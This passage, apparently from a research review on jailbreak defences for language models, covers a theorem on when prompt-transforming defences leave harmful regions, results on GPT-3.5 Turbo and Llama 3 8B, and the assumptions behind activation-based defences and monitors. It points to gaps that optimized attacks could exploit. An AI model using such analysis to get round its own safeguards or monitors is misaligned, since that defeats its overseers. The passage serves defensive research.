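f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z).

Here dist(x, z) is the distance between the two prompts. K is the largest factor by which D can stretch the distance between any two prompts, and ℓ is the largest change in harm score per unit of distance that D moves a prompt. In the one-dimensional example, ℓ and K are both 1, so the condition is x > 0.5 + 2(x − 0.5), which no prompt above 0.5 meets.

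The condition holds when harm rises steeply near z but D mostly moves prompts in ways that barely affect harm. For example, a defence might change a prompt's tone even though the harm comes from its subject. A defence that lowers harm quickly has a larger ℓ, so the condition is much harder to meet.

Bhatt and colleagues' experiments show how much this matters. They mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same search method and found that 66 of 82 cells were unsafe. To meet the condition, they built an artificial defence that moved prompts at an angle of 89.5° to the direction that would lower harm fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, along with 65 others. When the researchers instead used a discontinuous defence that could move unsafe prompts up to eight grid steps, no cell stayed unsafe.

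Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama 3 8B. One filtered out prompts with improbable text, another paraphrased prompts, and the third rewrote them according to safety principles.

| Defence | Share of grid filled | Harmful share of filled cells | Original harmful cells that stayed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 93.9% | n/a |
| Filter | 52.6% | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Paraphrase | 50.9% | 89.0% | 70.0% |
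| Rewriter | 18.7% | 91.5% | 27.3% |

With the rewriter in place, the number of harmful cells fell from 370 to about 107 because the search filled far fewer cells overall. The harmful share of filled cells, which they emphasize, hardly changed. The rewriter still removed most of the basin from the map, although a longer search might have found some of it again.

Munshi and colleagues also report that none of the defences violated a lower bound on the harm score. With the constants they measured for the rewriter, the bound is about 0.5 − 89d, where d is the distance from the safe region. Neighbouring cells are about 0.04 apart, and at that distance the bound is far below zero. A harm score can't be negative, so no result at that distance could have violated the bound. The bounds for the other two defences fall even faster.

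Bhatt and colleagues list many real defences that the theorem does not cover: safety training, changes to the model's architecture, classifiers that reject prompts, blocklists, filters on the model's output, and human review. The theorem therefore does not apply to Yu and colleagues' training or Peng and colleagues' classifier. It also does not apply to activation capping, which changes activations instead of prompts.

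Real prompts are also sequences of separate tokens, so they don't form a continuous space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues instead prove that any defence which leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must map at least two different prompts to the same one. This is a minor limitation, since a defence could replace every harmful request with the same harmless one.

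### One shared state or a few

Attacks optimized against a particular monitor can make it less effective, so results on existing attacks are a best case. The defences differ in how much they need attacks to converge on the same failure states.

| Defence | What must be true of attacks |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on activations from known attacks | New attacks produce activations similar to those of known attacks |
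| Training with one refusal direction removed | Most attacks work mainly by weakening that direction |
| Training several refusal directions | No attack weakens all of them at once |
| Activation capping | Attacks move the model away from its assistant persona |
| Steering trained on simulated activations | Real attacks stay within the range of simulated states |
| Rapid response | Attacks within a family are similar, and new families appear slowly |

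Only the classifier requires attacks to lead to roughly one failure state, or at least to states that its training examples already cover. Activation capping and removing one direction during training require only that attacks move the model out of the same safe state, even if different attacks lead to different failure states. The evidence that attacks do this is better for refusal than for persona, since many attacks succeed without changing the model's character.

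The other three defences can work with a few separate failure states, although each additional state makes more work for the defender, who may need another refusal direction, a wider range of simulated activations or another set of examples. If almost any large shift in activations can stop a model from refusing, as the random-shift experiment on Vicuna suggested, these methods would always leave gaps. A defender would then do better to keep activations within their normal range, and would have to do so along many more directions than activation capping controls.
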